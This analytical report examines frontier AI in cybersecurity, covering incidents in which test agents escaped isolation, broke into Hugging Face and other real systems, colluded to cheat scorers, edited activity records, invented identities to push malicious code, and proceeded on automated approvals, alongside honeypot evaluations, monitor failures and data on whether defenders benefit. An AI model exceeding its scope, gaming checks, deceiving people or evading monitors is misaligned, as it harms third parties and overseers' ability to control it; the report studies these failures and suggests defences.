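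These figures date from the summer and don't cover newer models such as GPT-6 Astra or the open-weight GLM 5.3, but other estimates are similar. Kraprayoon and Mittelsteadt put Chinese models three to seven months behind American ones. In June Anthropic expected many other companies to have models as capable as Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, possibly without safeguards against misuse. If AISI's range still holds, open-weight models, which developers can't withdraw once released, would match GPT-6 Cyber between March and June 2027.

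A lead of this length leaves little time to admit defenders gradually. The organisations that joined Glasswing in June started about two months after the launch partners. If open models had taken four to seven months to match Mythos Preview, the June group would have had only two to five months with a better model than attackers could download. Slow vetting therefore shortens the lead even for defenders who eventually pass it.

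## Do agents stay within authorised scope?

Vetting a model's users and specifying which systems an agent may touch are of little use if the agent doesn't stay where its user sends it. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI disclosed a series of cybersecurity tests in which agents, without being asked to, had left their practice targets, broken into real companies' systems and tried to deceive real people.

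### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

The most serious case was the intrusion into Hugging Face, whose responders then struggled to get commercial models to read the evidence. OpenAI was using ExploitGym to measure the abilities of GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model it never planned to release. OpenAI (2026) says it had reduced the models' refusals and turned off its misuse classifiers. The agents ran in isolated environments with no direct internet access. They could install software through an internal service, for which they all used the same credentials.

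From 8 July the agents got past this isolation. They inferred that Hugging Face might hold solutions to their tasks, found credentials its users had left exposed online, and used them to get in. According to OpenAI's August technical report, they ran commands on 41 workers (programs that process data) in Hugging Face's production systems, gained administrator-level access to a connected group of machines, and downloaded four private code repositories. They also used accounts on four other services.

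The agents did less damage than their access allowed. Forlini reports that most of their 17,600 actions failed, and that every destructive request they made to Hugging Face's cloud systems was for a simulation only. But they took private data, and Hugging Face didn't learn who the intruder was until 20 July.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. Its agents had been leaving each other messages in the software service since May, and around the end of that month an internal team noticed both the messages and forbidden internet access. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert. The on-call staff traced it to ExploitGym and advised that the test didn't need to stop. In early July the agents overloaded the service until it failed, so OpenAI took it offline and revoked their credentials. It resumed testing on 7 July, and the agents were on the internet again the next day.

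On 17 July, after Hugging Face announced the break-in, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether OpenAI's own data was affected. OpenAI's monitoring raised another alert on 19 July. The next day, its responders found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of those credentials after the break-in.

Three investigators from METR and Redwood Research, two AI safety organisations, spent six days at OpenAI studying why the agents behaved this way and published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). In a summary, Greenblatt (2026) writes that about 1,200 agents helped each other cheat and about 700 joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so they could trick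 it. Some also tried to alter the records of their own activity, although the investigators did not see them change the authoritative copy.

The agents' actions rarely seemed intended to deceive people. GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for about 5% of the activity, and most of the rest came from the research model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and to work with other agents. The incident is therefore stronger evidence about what a very persistent model can do with its safeguards off than about the models OpenAI sells.

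### Nineteen actions in AISI's test

In a test that AISI ran in late July, the agents already had internet access, so they didn't need to escape. AISI gave them access so that they could download tools as a human attacker would, and it turned off the developers' classifiers to measure the models' full ability. Each agent had to break into three connected practice networks and retrieve a hidden piece of data. According to OpenAI (2026), the instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but gave no rules for using the internet.

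AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) lists 19 actions outside the authorised scope, in 10 of the 122 runs. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of them and GPT-5.6 Sol took two, both in one run. Mythos 5 therefore left the scope in 9 of its 43 runs (21%) and GPT-5.6 Sol in 1 of 35 (3%). These rates are rough, partly because the runs influenced each other. One agent left accounts and public instructions for others working on the same challenge, and later agents found and used them.

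In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It researched the project's maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press one maintainer to approve the change. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The maintainer refused the code.

GPT-5.6 Sol's actions were less serious. It reused a credential that another developer's agent had left exposed, registered accounts with outside services, and made a server containing attack code reachable from the internet. The server didn't work as intended, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone.

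On 28 July, three days after the behaviour began, AISI's general security monitoring detected unusual data leaving its systems. Staff stopped the runs within about an hour. AISI found no real-world harm as a result, but it notes that in several cases "the margin between failure and success was narrow" and depended on people being alert rather than on a technical barrier.

### Practice targets that were real

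In another test, Irregular asked OpenAI's models to find hidden information in a simulated environment. According to the instructions, the models had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it open. The fictional target happened to have the same name as a real website. A model broke into the real site, then found and used credentials to operate it. Irregular told OpenAI on 29 July and has found no harm beyond the site's own data.

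Anthropic disclosed four similar incidents between July and September. Anthropic (2026) reports that all four happened in tests built by the same outside partner. The instructions incorrectly told Claude that it had no internet access and did not specify which systems were in scope. The models ran without the security safeguards of the released products.

| Model | What it did | What followed |
| --- | --- | --- |
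| Claude Mythos 5 | Published a malicious package in the main public store of Python software | Fifteen systems installed it, and the model used credentials from one of them to enter a security company's database |
| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Attacked a real company with a name similar to the fictional target's | It downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records |
| An internal research model | Broke into accounts of unrelated organisations | It stopped when it realised they were real |
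| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into other organisations' systems after failing to abort its task | Anthropic's preliminary view is that this was no worse than the other three |

Anthropic discovered these incidents by searching old transcripts. Its first search, of about 141,000, found three incidents but missed one from January, in which an agent running Opus 4.6 broke into real systems. Anthropic learned of that one only in August. A wider search of 481 million transcripts found no others as severe.

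At first, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because Claude kept writing that it was in a simulation. Anthropic changed its mind after replaying parts of the transcripts with altered evidence. When its researchers made it clearer to Mythos 5 that the systems were real, the model acknowledged more possible harm but mostly carried on, stopping only when the evidence was unambiguous. Fresh copies of Mythos 5 that saw the same computer output without the earlier context were much more likely to recognise that the system was real.

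Anthropic concludes that the model's reasoning was biased towards whatever let it continue. If that is right, telling an agent to leave real systems alone is not enough, because it may wrongly conclude that the systems are fake. Opus 4.7, by contrast, recognised that the company was real but wrongly assumed it was a permitted target because it was reachable and its name matched.

### What the incidents have in common

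All the agents had reduced safeguards, and all of them reached the internet. AISI had allowed internet access, Irregular and Anthropic's partner had left it open by mistake, and the Hugging Face agents found their own way to it. Credentials that people or other agents had shared or exposed also appear repeatedly, and they let an agent go from looking at a system to acting inside it.

The agents' instructions were often incomplete or false. AISI set no rules for internet use, and the prompts in Anthropic's tests described the network incorrectly. This explains less of the Hugging Face case, since many of those agents knew they were cheating and tried to hide it from the scorer.

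Several tasks were also extremely hard or had no permitted solution. In some of AISI's runs, a faulty prompt implied that the agent could succeed only by going beyond its task. AISI thinks such tasks make models more likely to break rules, although Mythos 5 also broke rules in some runs with correct instructions.

None of this proves what caused the behaviour. Reduced safeguards are normal in tests of attacking ability, and 112 of AISI's 122 runs stayed within scope. Experiments that change one condition give better evidence of cause. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes one in which AISI placed GPT-6 Astra in simulated security challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be available by accident. Other language models imitated the outside world, so nothing real was at risk.

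When the instructions didn't mention the internet, Astra attacked targets outside the scope in 60 of 499 runs (12%). When they more explicitly ruled out the internet, Astra did so in 2 of 500 runs (0.4%). Anthropic saw a similar effect in Opus 4.7, which went ahead with an attack much less often when researchers added clues that nobody had authorised it. A clear scope therefore seems to prevent most of these violations, at least in models that respond to clues about authorisation as Opus 4.7 did. Mythos 5's response to evidence about the real world is less reassuring.

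Anthropic found that the classifiers it ships with Claude Fable 5 would have blocked the three incidents it studied in depth, and that the checks on autonomous actions in its coding product would have blocked two. One experimental monitor that reads a model's reasoning missed the Mythos 5 incident because it also judged, from that reasoning, that the environment was simulated.

### The honeypot test

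After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test to measure how often a model attacks something outside its task when the task is too hard. The test uses some of the hardest ExploitGym tasks, in which a working exploit reveals a flag, or piece of secret data. OpenAI added two honeypots, decoy services that reveal who attacks them, to the surrounding test system. Breaking into them also leads to a flag and takes about as much effort as an easier ExploitGym task, but they are not part of the assignment. An agent passes if it leaves them alone, even when all its attempts at the assigned task have failed.

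The results for OpenAI's two specialised security models and its general model Astra, which OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* announcement accompanies with the promise of a model that stays within the scope researchers set, were:

| Model | Runs in which it attacked a forbidden service | Expected number in 10,000 runs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6-Cyber | 5.51% | 551 |
| GPT-6 Cyber | 0.07% | 7 |
| GPT-6 Astra | None | 0 observed |

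The fall from 551 to 7 is too large to be due to chance, but the difference between 7 and 0 may well be. A rate of 0.07% requires at least about 1,300 runs. If OpenAI ran Astra 1,400 times and saw no attacks, its true rate could still be about 0.2%, or 21 in 10,000.

At a rate of seven in 10,000, a company that ran 1,000 such tasks would have about an even chance of at least one violation. Agents should have less reason to exceed their scope on most real tasks, because OpenAI deliberately chose nearly impossible tasks for this test. But a real network contains far more than two forbidden services that an agent could access.

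The results also depend on how OpenAI runs the test. In OpenAI's September system card, GPT-5.6 Sol mounted a substantial attack on the planted services in 55.4% of runs at its highest reasoning effort, ten times the later figure for GPT-5.6-Cyber. Axios notes that GPT-5.6-Cyber is the more permissive model, so it would be surprising if it attacked so much less often under the same test settings. OpenAI revised some of its alignment tests later in September, and different settings may account for much of the gap.

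Astra's result of zero in the September test is more impressive because the model solved the assigned task only 1.3% of the time. In nearly all the other runs, it failed and still did not take the shortcut. OpenAI had not built training exercises to imitate this test, but it had penalised cheating in other tasks, and the effect of that training seems to have carried over to an unfamiliar situation.

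Astra left its authorised scope in 12% of AISI's simulations when the instructions did not mention the internet, and AISI found that it did so more often than previous OpenAI models. A planted service inside a test system and an open-source project on the internet are both forbidden targets, but Astra evidently does not recognise or avoid them equally well, so one honeypot test can't establish that a model stays within scope in general.

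### Do models recognise these tests?

An agent might leave a decoy alone because it suspects it is being watched. OpenAI checked for this by having another model read the agents' written reasoning. The agents discussed how OpenAI might be testing or grading them much more in the honeypot test than in simulated coding work. Astra mostly wondered whether the task was intentionally impossible. GPT-5.6 Sol also reasoned about how the honeypot was built, but still attacked in more than half of its runs.

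A model's written reasoning is an imperfect guide to what it has noticed. OpenAI found that Astra is better than GPT-5.6 Sol at controlling its reasoning and less likely to include incriminating information in it. Apollo Research tested Astra for deception and found that it mentioned being tested in 50.6% of samples at the highest effort. Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour in its tests were not substantial evidence about the model in either direction.

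Test results can be distorted in either direction when a model suspects its environment is fake. It may behave better than it would on a real network because it suspects a honeypot, or it may attack because it expects no harm. Anthropic encountered the second problem when it recreated the Mythos 5 incident in a simulation. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

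That makes the 30% hard to interpret, but it isn't a good excuse, because Mythos 5 wrote the same thing while attacking real systems. An agent that treats "this is probably a simulation" as permission will eventually mistake a real system for a simulated one.

### Test settings and authorised work

The developers mainly argue that the test conditions were unusual. Testers told models to carry out attacks, with safeguards off, on tasks that were sometimes impossible. Anthropic considers such behaviour unlikely in ordinary use, when nobody is asking Claude to attack anything, and AISI sees no clear sign of similar activity outside tests. This is a good answer for someone who uses a model to write emails or summarise logs.

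That answer is much weaker for authorised security work. A penetration tester does ask the agent to attack something, gives it live tools, and often connects it to a network from which it can reach other companies. OpenAI also gives approved defenders models that refuse fewer requests. An authorised test has two of the conditions that recur in the incidents by design, internet access and reduced safeguards. The agent will probably also encounter a third, exposed credentials, because finding them is part of the job.

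There are reasons to expect a lower rate of violations in professional penetration tests than in the incidents, but nobody has published a rate for real tests. A professional test has written rules of engagement, so its scope should be clearer than in Anthropic's tests. The model's developer usually still monitors the account, and OpenAI now checks all of Astra's tool use outside the company for signs that the model is exceeding its instructions. A customer's agent is also unlikely to find 1,200 other agents working on the same problem.

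The closest public evidence is about coding. OpenAI replayed the final stage of 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, with Astra and with GPT-5.6 Sol. A monitor then flagged actions that a reasonable user would not expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking. Astra received 34 flags and GPT-5.6 Sol received 73, or about 6 and 13 per 10,000 tasks.

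Several of Astra's violations involved access. In one, an employee asked it to find out why a service was sending duplicate notifications. Astra extracted the service's secret credential and used it to read the company's messages. In another, Astra was denied access to an ordinary route for adding test users, so it used an administrative connection to write to the database directly. Astra was flagged for searching for credentials more often than GPT-5.6 Sol, even though it had fewer flags in total.

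The rates may not apply elsewhere, because the tasks came from one company and the tool results were simulated. But these employees were not asking for attacks or setting impossible challenges, so agents' tendency to use whatever access they can find evidently also occurs in routine work, though rarely and with milder consequences.

### An incident-response agent with administrator credentials

The Hugging Face agents took almost 13 hours to get from running code in one worker to administrative control across several groups of machines. An incident-response agent with administrator credentials has that control from the start. It can leave its authorised scope just by using a valid password on the wrong machine, and the login will look legitimate.

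An agent responding to an intrusion also works under many of the conditions that contributed to the incidents. Some of the credentials in the logs may open other companies' systems. A team under pressure may give the agent a loose instruction such as "get the intruder out", which may be impossible with the evidence available. The trail may lead to a supplier's network or a server the intruder has hijacked. If the agent follows the trail into either one, it has broken into a third party's system, even if it finds something useful.

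A team can reduce this risk with little effort by writing a clearer scope. The instructions should name the systems the agent may change, state whether it may use the internet, and forbid it to use any credentials it finds in the evidence. Least privilege is still necessary, because even Astra's 0.4% violation rate under clearer instructions would mean 40 violations in 10,000 runs, and a single violation with an administrator's password could shut down a hospital.

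The agent shouldn't be able to treat a request for approval as approval. In AISI's simulations, Astra often asked the user for permission (81%), but sometimes went ahead after receiving only automated replies (27%), including cases where its reasoning identified the replies as automated. The separate approval record that Shayoni and colleagues tested should prevent this.

The team also needs to tell its own agent from the intruder, since both may scan the network, open sensitive files and disable accounts. OpenAI's staff let a test continue after an alert because they knew which test had caused it. A separate account for the agent would make its actions easy to pick out in the logs. Whoever watches those logs needs the authority to stop the agent at once and should judge it by what it does rather than by how it explains itself, since Mythos 5's explanations misled a monitor built to catch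 such behaviour.

Finally, an incident-response agent needs a way to stop, report that it couldn't remove the intruder with the access it has, and hand the case to a person. The early version of Opus 4.6 broke into other organisations' systems after trying and failing to abort its task.

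## Do defenders gain more than attackers?

An agent that stays within its authorised scope still helps only the side that runs it, and attackers and defenders both use agents to search the same software for flaws. Attackers who find a flaw first can exploit it until somebody notices. If the software's maker finds it first, defenders benefit only if the maker fixes it and users install the fix before attackers exploit the flaw. Attackers can also learn where the flaw is from the published fix.

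### When finding a flaw helps

Suppose 10,000 organisations run a program with a hidden flaw. If the maker never finds it, there is a 10% chance that attackers will, and they can then attack all 10,000, so the average number of victims is 1,000. If the maker finds the flaw and publishes a fix, 90% of the organisations install it in time, but attackers use the flaw against the other 1,000. In this invented case, finding the flaw does not reduce the average number of victims.

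More generally, finding and publishing a flaw reduces attacks if

q × (1 − u) < p

where p is the chance that attackers would have found and used the flaw by themselves, q is the chance that they use it once it is public, and u is the share of users who install the fix in time. In the example, p is 0.1, q is 1 and u is 0.9, so the two sides are equal.

The value of q in the example is pessimistic, because attackers ignore most published flaws. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (Mosk, 2026) analysed public records and found signs of exploitation within three months for only about 1% of vulnerabilities. If q is 1% and half of users update in time, publishing a flaw helps whenever attackers had more than a one in 200 chance of finding it anyway.

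When attackers have better models, p rises, which makes it more important for defenders to search first. But q also rises and u falls, because attackers need less time and skill to turn a published fix into an exploit.

### Six months of Project Glasswing

Mosk used these records to study Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. He compared 13 firms with access, including Microsoft, Google and Anthropic, with 267 Chinese firms, which Anthropic's terms bar from using any of its models. Mosk also tested adding nine Russian firms, but they contributed only ten vulnerabilities and did not change the result.

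The method measures how the gap between the two groups changed from the six months before the launch to the six months after it. Lasting differences, such as Microsoft having far more software than a maker of home routers, cancel out. The result would be wrong if something else had changed for only one group around April. Mosk found no clear sign that the groups were diverging before the launch, and found no effect when testing a pretend launch date one year earlier.

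Relative to the Chinese firms, the firms with access disclosed about 36 more vulnerabilities per firm per month, more than doubling their earlier average of 29. High-impact vulnerabilities rose about two and a half times. The increase included both the memory errors that AI finds most easily and flaws that no automatic test can confirm, such as missing permission checks. The firms' own security teams found about 4 vulnerabilities per firm per month before getting access and 32 afterwards.

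Mosk found that software makers took no longer than before to fix flaws that outsiders had reported through the Zero Day Initiative, a Trend Micro programme that passes such reports on to them. The data rule out a slowdown of more than about 13%. Linux distributors still passed on the software makers' fixes within a median of one day.

However, these figures cover only flaws that makers had fixed and disclosed. According to Mosk, Anthropic reported that its partners had found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities within a month, most of them still undisclosed. The 13 firms disclosed about 470 extra flaws a month, and at that pace disclosing 10,000 would take 21 months. The two figures may not cover the same organisations, but they suggest a large backlog of known flaws that are not yet fully repaired.

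### Did attacks fall?

Mosk also measured how often attackers exploited the published flaws. Because exploitation of Chinese products usually comes to light late, the study repeats the comparison with 26 large firms from other countries, using data up to May 2026:

| Change at the firms with access | Compared with Chinese firms | Compared with large non-Chinese firms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Vulnerabilities disclosed | Up about 120% | Up about 40% |
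| Share exploited within one month | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% | Down 0.6 points from 1.6% (may be chance) |
| Share exploited within three months | Down 0.8 points from 1.7% (may be chance) | Down 1.2 points from 1.9% |
| Share already exploited when disclosed (zero-days) | Down 0.8 points from 1.2% | Down 0.9 points from 1.4% |

The zero-day share fell by about 70% in the first comparison and 60% in the second, but this doesn't necessarily mean defenders did better. It is a share of disclosed flaws, so it can fall without any change in the number of attacks. If attackers exploit 14 of 1,000 published flaws, the share is 1.4%. If makers then publish 2,200 flaws and attackers still exploit 14, the share drops to 0.6%.

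That is roughly what happened. Before and after the launch, the firms together disclosed about 6.5 vulnerabilities a month that attackers exploited within three months. The number of zero-days did not change detectably either. Mosk attributes the lower share to this dilution but, because the group has only 13 firms, calls the decline "suggestive rather than established".

The result is still mildly good news for defenders, because the firms published far more information about their weaknesses and attackers made no detectable use of the additions. A widely used scoring system rated the new flaws just as likely to be exploited as earlier ones, and the number with publicly available exploit code rose by about two thirds, so the lack of detectable use can't be explained by the flaws looking harmless. However, the counts are so small that Mosk can rule out a doubling of attacks but not a moderate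 rise or fall.

The benefit may also take longer to appear. Before the launch, attackers had probably already developed most of the zero-days they used between April and September. If the firms are now removing flaws that attackers would have found next year, the number of zero-days should fall later.

### What the comparison leaves open

Anthropic chose the participants, which are among the world's largest software companies and have security teams that can check and fix the flaws a model finds. The same access might help a company with three programmers much less.

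Chinese firms are also an awkward comparison. They must report flaws to a government ministry within two days and are not allowed to share details with most foreign organisations. Five companies account for about two thirds of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities, and two of those companies, Tenda and TOTOLINK, make routers. Mosk found no evidence that Chinese disclosure practices changed around the launch, so the reporting rules probably don't explain the rise in disclosures. The results on exploitation are more fragile, because attackers exploited only eight of the Chinese firms' vulnerabilities within three months of disclosure, compared with 59 for the firms with access.

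The 40% rise relative to the other large firms is a useful check, but it covers only the first two months. Some of those firms may have gained access when Glasswing expanded in June. Oracle, which was not a launch partner, went from 28 disclosures a month to more than 700.

Some of the gain may not have required a restricted model. Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6 to ordinary customers in February, and the Chinese firms could not use that model either. When Mosk allowed for a separate change starting that month, the increase linked to Mythos Preview fell to about 63%, with another 57% linked to the February change. Part of that 57% is probably also due to Mythos, since the launch partners were already using it in March. Even so, the result gives some support to people who want capable models to be widely available to defenders.

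Outside researchers may have responded too. Mosk followed 7,237 people and teams who report flaws in other companies' software, often for a reward. After the launch, a researcher who had worked only on the Glasswing firms' code reported 57% fewer vulnerabilities there and about two and a half times as many in the code of other non-Chinese firms. If Glasswing caused this shift, companies without the model got some extra help finding flaws. But part of the decline may continue an earlier trend, and even among the most exposed researchers it amounts to about one fewer report each every two years.

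Attackers can also change targets. If Microsoft's software becomes harder to attack, a criminal may turn to a smaller company's product. A comparison between firms would then show the Glasswing firms becoming safer even if the total number of attacks stayed the same.

Two gaps in the study matter most for the wider argument. Mosk could see when makers released fixes, but not whether or when users installed them, so u in the formula remains unknown. Attackers also did not have Mythos Preview during these six months. The study therefore shows what happens when large defenders have a better model than anyone else, as supporters of restricted release intend. It provides little evidence about what happens when everyone has the same model, and open-weight models have recently trailed the best closed ones by only a few months.

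### Government code, Linux and Firefox

*When AI Leaves the Lab*, a report by the Government Cyber Coordination Centre, describes a British pilot in which nine public bodies used frontier models for a month in 2026 to search the government's published code. The centre is a partnership between the NCSC and the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology. The teams recorded 407 findings and spent £13,000 on the models, or about £32 per finding, not counting staff time.

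Some of the 407 findings were critical, including flaws that could have exposed data or let an outsider run code on government systems. The teams have fixed all the critical ones and found no sign that anyone had exploited any of the 407. The centre doesn't say how many of the less serious findings the teams have fixed, but other protections already covered some of them.

The pilot had no comparison group, so it can't show how much the same people would have found with older tools. It also covered only code that had been extensively checked before publication. A second phase will include private code, which may contain more flaws but is also harder for outsiders to search.

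The centre concluded that the choice of model mattered less than how the teams used it, and that many models at or near the frontier scan code about equally well in a good harness. This is equally encouraging for a defender who can't get into a trusted access programme and an attacker with an open-weight model.

The teams also found that agents produced possible flaws much faster than people could check them, and the centre warns that "Finding isn't the same as fixing". *A thousand fewer paths to root*, which OpenAI published in November 2026, shows how large this gap can become. In one run on the Linux kernel, the company's security model confirmed 948 flaws that let someone with an ordinary account take full control of a computer, and it wrote a patch for each. The run cost $1.2 million, or about $1,270 per flaw.

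Fadilpašić (2026), in *OpenAI says its cyber model found and patched nearly 1000 Linux kernel issues*, adds that a third of the flaws were being publicly discussed, so anyone who followed those discussions could have started work on an exploit. The model's patches protect nobody until the kernel's maintainers accept them, distributors ship them and users install them. OpenAI reports that the maintainers are moving quickly, but the benefit to defenders depends on how many of the 948 flaws remain on machines in use.

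Defenders have to repair all 948 flaws, but an attacker who has already got into a machine needs only one. A criminal with a comparable model could easily afford to find one at OpenAI's average price. Criminals can't openly buy GPT-6 Cyber, but they can download other models. TechSpot (2026) reports that one of these, the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.3, recently helped find more than 1,000 critical vulnerabilities in major open-source projects, including Linux.

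The kernel's maintainers have so far kept up better than one might expect. According to TechSpot, each release used to fix about 500 catalogued vulnerabilities, while recent releases have fixed nearly 2,000. Repair capacity can evidently grow, at least in a project with many skilled contributors. These figures don't show how many known flaws remain unfixed.

Anthropic writes that Claude Opus 4.6 found flaws in the part of the Firefox 147 browser that runs code from web pages, and that version 148 fixed all of them. The company then tested how well its models could exploit the same flaws. Opus 4.6 produced a working exploit only twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. An exploit for this one component may not get past the browser's other protections. Still, the move from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview considerably increased the risk to anyone who had not installed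 version 148.

### After the fix is published

An update to open-source software shows everyone which lines of code changed, and an attacker can work backwards from those lines to the flaw. Earlier research that Mosk cites found that attacks become more frequent, sometimes by several orders of magnitude, after a flaw or its fix is published. It also found that many organisations install updates slowly.

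A Linux flaw nicknamed "Copy Fail", in the kernel since 2017, shows how quickly this can happen. University of Toronto's *“Copy Fail” Linux kernel LPE and container escape* (2026), a notice dated 30 April, reports that researchers found the flaw with AI-assisted analysis and disclosed it publicly. Borecraft's *CVE-2026-31431 · "Copy Fail"* (2026) records that on 1 May the US government's cyber security agency added the flaw to its list of those under active attack and gave federal agencies until 15 May to install the fix. An organisation that updates monthly could easily have installed it too late. Mosk's averages are compatible with cases like this, because one widely exploited flaw can do more harm than many that attackers ignore.

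Sometimes the details of a flaw become public before there is a fix. *Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes how, in October 2026, the Zero Day Initiative sent reports of six Linux flaws to public mailing lists as well as to maintainers. One report came with a working exploit for a flaw in code that an earlier repair had missed. Nobody had reported attacks when the security company Sysdig examined the case a few days later, but several of the flaws still had no fix in any released kernel.

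Two critical flaws in the web language PHP took even longer to repair. OpenAI's *Patch the Planet* describes two months of work by maintainers, researchers and security companies. The company Calif had found one of the flaws with GPT-5.6 Sol, and the security company Wiz independently found both. If two groups of defenders can find the same flaw at about the same time, attackers may be able to find it as well. In the formula, p is then high, so leaving such flaws alone would be dangerous, but p is also high during the two months of repair.

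Old systems are the hardest case. Some hospital equipment and factory controllers run software that its maker no longer updates, or that the owner can't restart without stopping essential work. For these systems u is zero, so publishing a flaw makes the owner worse off whenever it makes an attack more likely. The owner can still benefit from knowing about the flaw by disconnecting the machine, restricting who can reach it or replacing it. Sysdig similarly advised users affected by the unfixed Linux flaws to turn off a vulnerable file-sharing component if they didn't need it, and otherwise to limit access to trusted networks. If a water utility can't take any of these steps, a model that finds many flaws in its old controller does little for the utility and may give an attacker a flaw to use.

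### Triage and incident response

Mosk's study, the British pilot and the work on Linux and Firefox are all about finding and fixing flaws. They don't show whether models help a SOC detect or remove intruders faster, which is what most defenders would use them for every day.

The evidence on using language models for log triage and incident response comes from recorded attacks, training exercises and companies' descriptions of their own systems. None of it compares similar organisations with and without the models during real attacks.

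The most useful measurements would be the time from an intruder's first action to detection, and from detection to containment. A quick assessment from a model doesn't necessarily shorten either. At Hugging Face, for example, the warning did not reach the person on call.

Recent attacks by agents suggest how fast defenders need to be. OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face and GPT-6.2 Astra on AISI's test network typically went from a first foothold to control in well under a day. A team that cuts its detection time from three weeks to three days would still be too slow to stop either, but one that cuts it from a day to two hours could save its network.

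Log triage may favour defenders more than the search for flaws does, because a correctly handled alert reveals almost nothing to attackers, unlike a published fix. Even a modest improvement in triage would therefore be nearly all gain for defenders, provided the agent doesn't dismiss real attacks or give attackers a way into the network.

### Measurements that would settle it

Researchers would need to track each flaw from its discovery until the last machine is protected. They would have to know which model found the flaw, when the software maker learned of it, when the fix came out, what share of machines had installed the fix on each following day, and when the first attack happened. Mosk had good data on publication and approximate dates for attacks. Software makers could supply much of the rest, including the number of flaws they know about but have not fixed. Researchers should also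 count attacks across all organisations, so that they don't mistake attackers moving from one victim to another for progress.

A company that manages security for many customers could test a model for triage and incident response by introducing it to customers in random order. Serious break-ins are rare, so counting them would require a large trial. If 5% of customers normally suffer one each year and the model prevents a third of them, the trial would need about 2,250 customers in each group to detect the difference reliably. Staging harmless attacks would allow a much smaller trial, because the company could measure how long detection took for every customer.

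The effect of open availability will be easier to measure once anyone can download a model as capable as Mythos Preview. If the number of exploited flaws then stays flat even at firms that never had early access, the case for restricting such models becomes much weaker. If it rises at those firms but not at the Glasswing firms, the head start was valuable, and the delay in getting access harmed the other firms.
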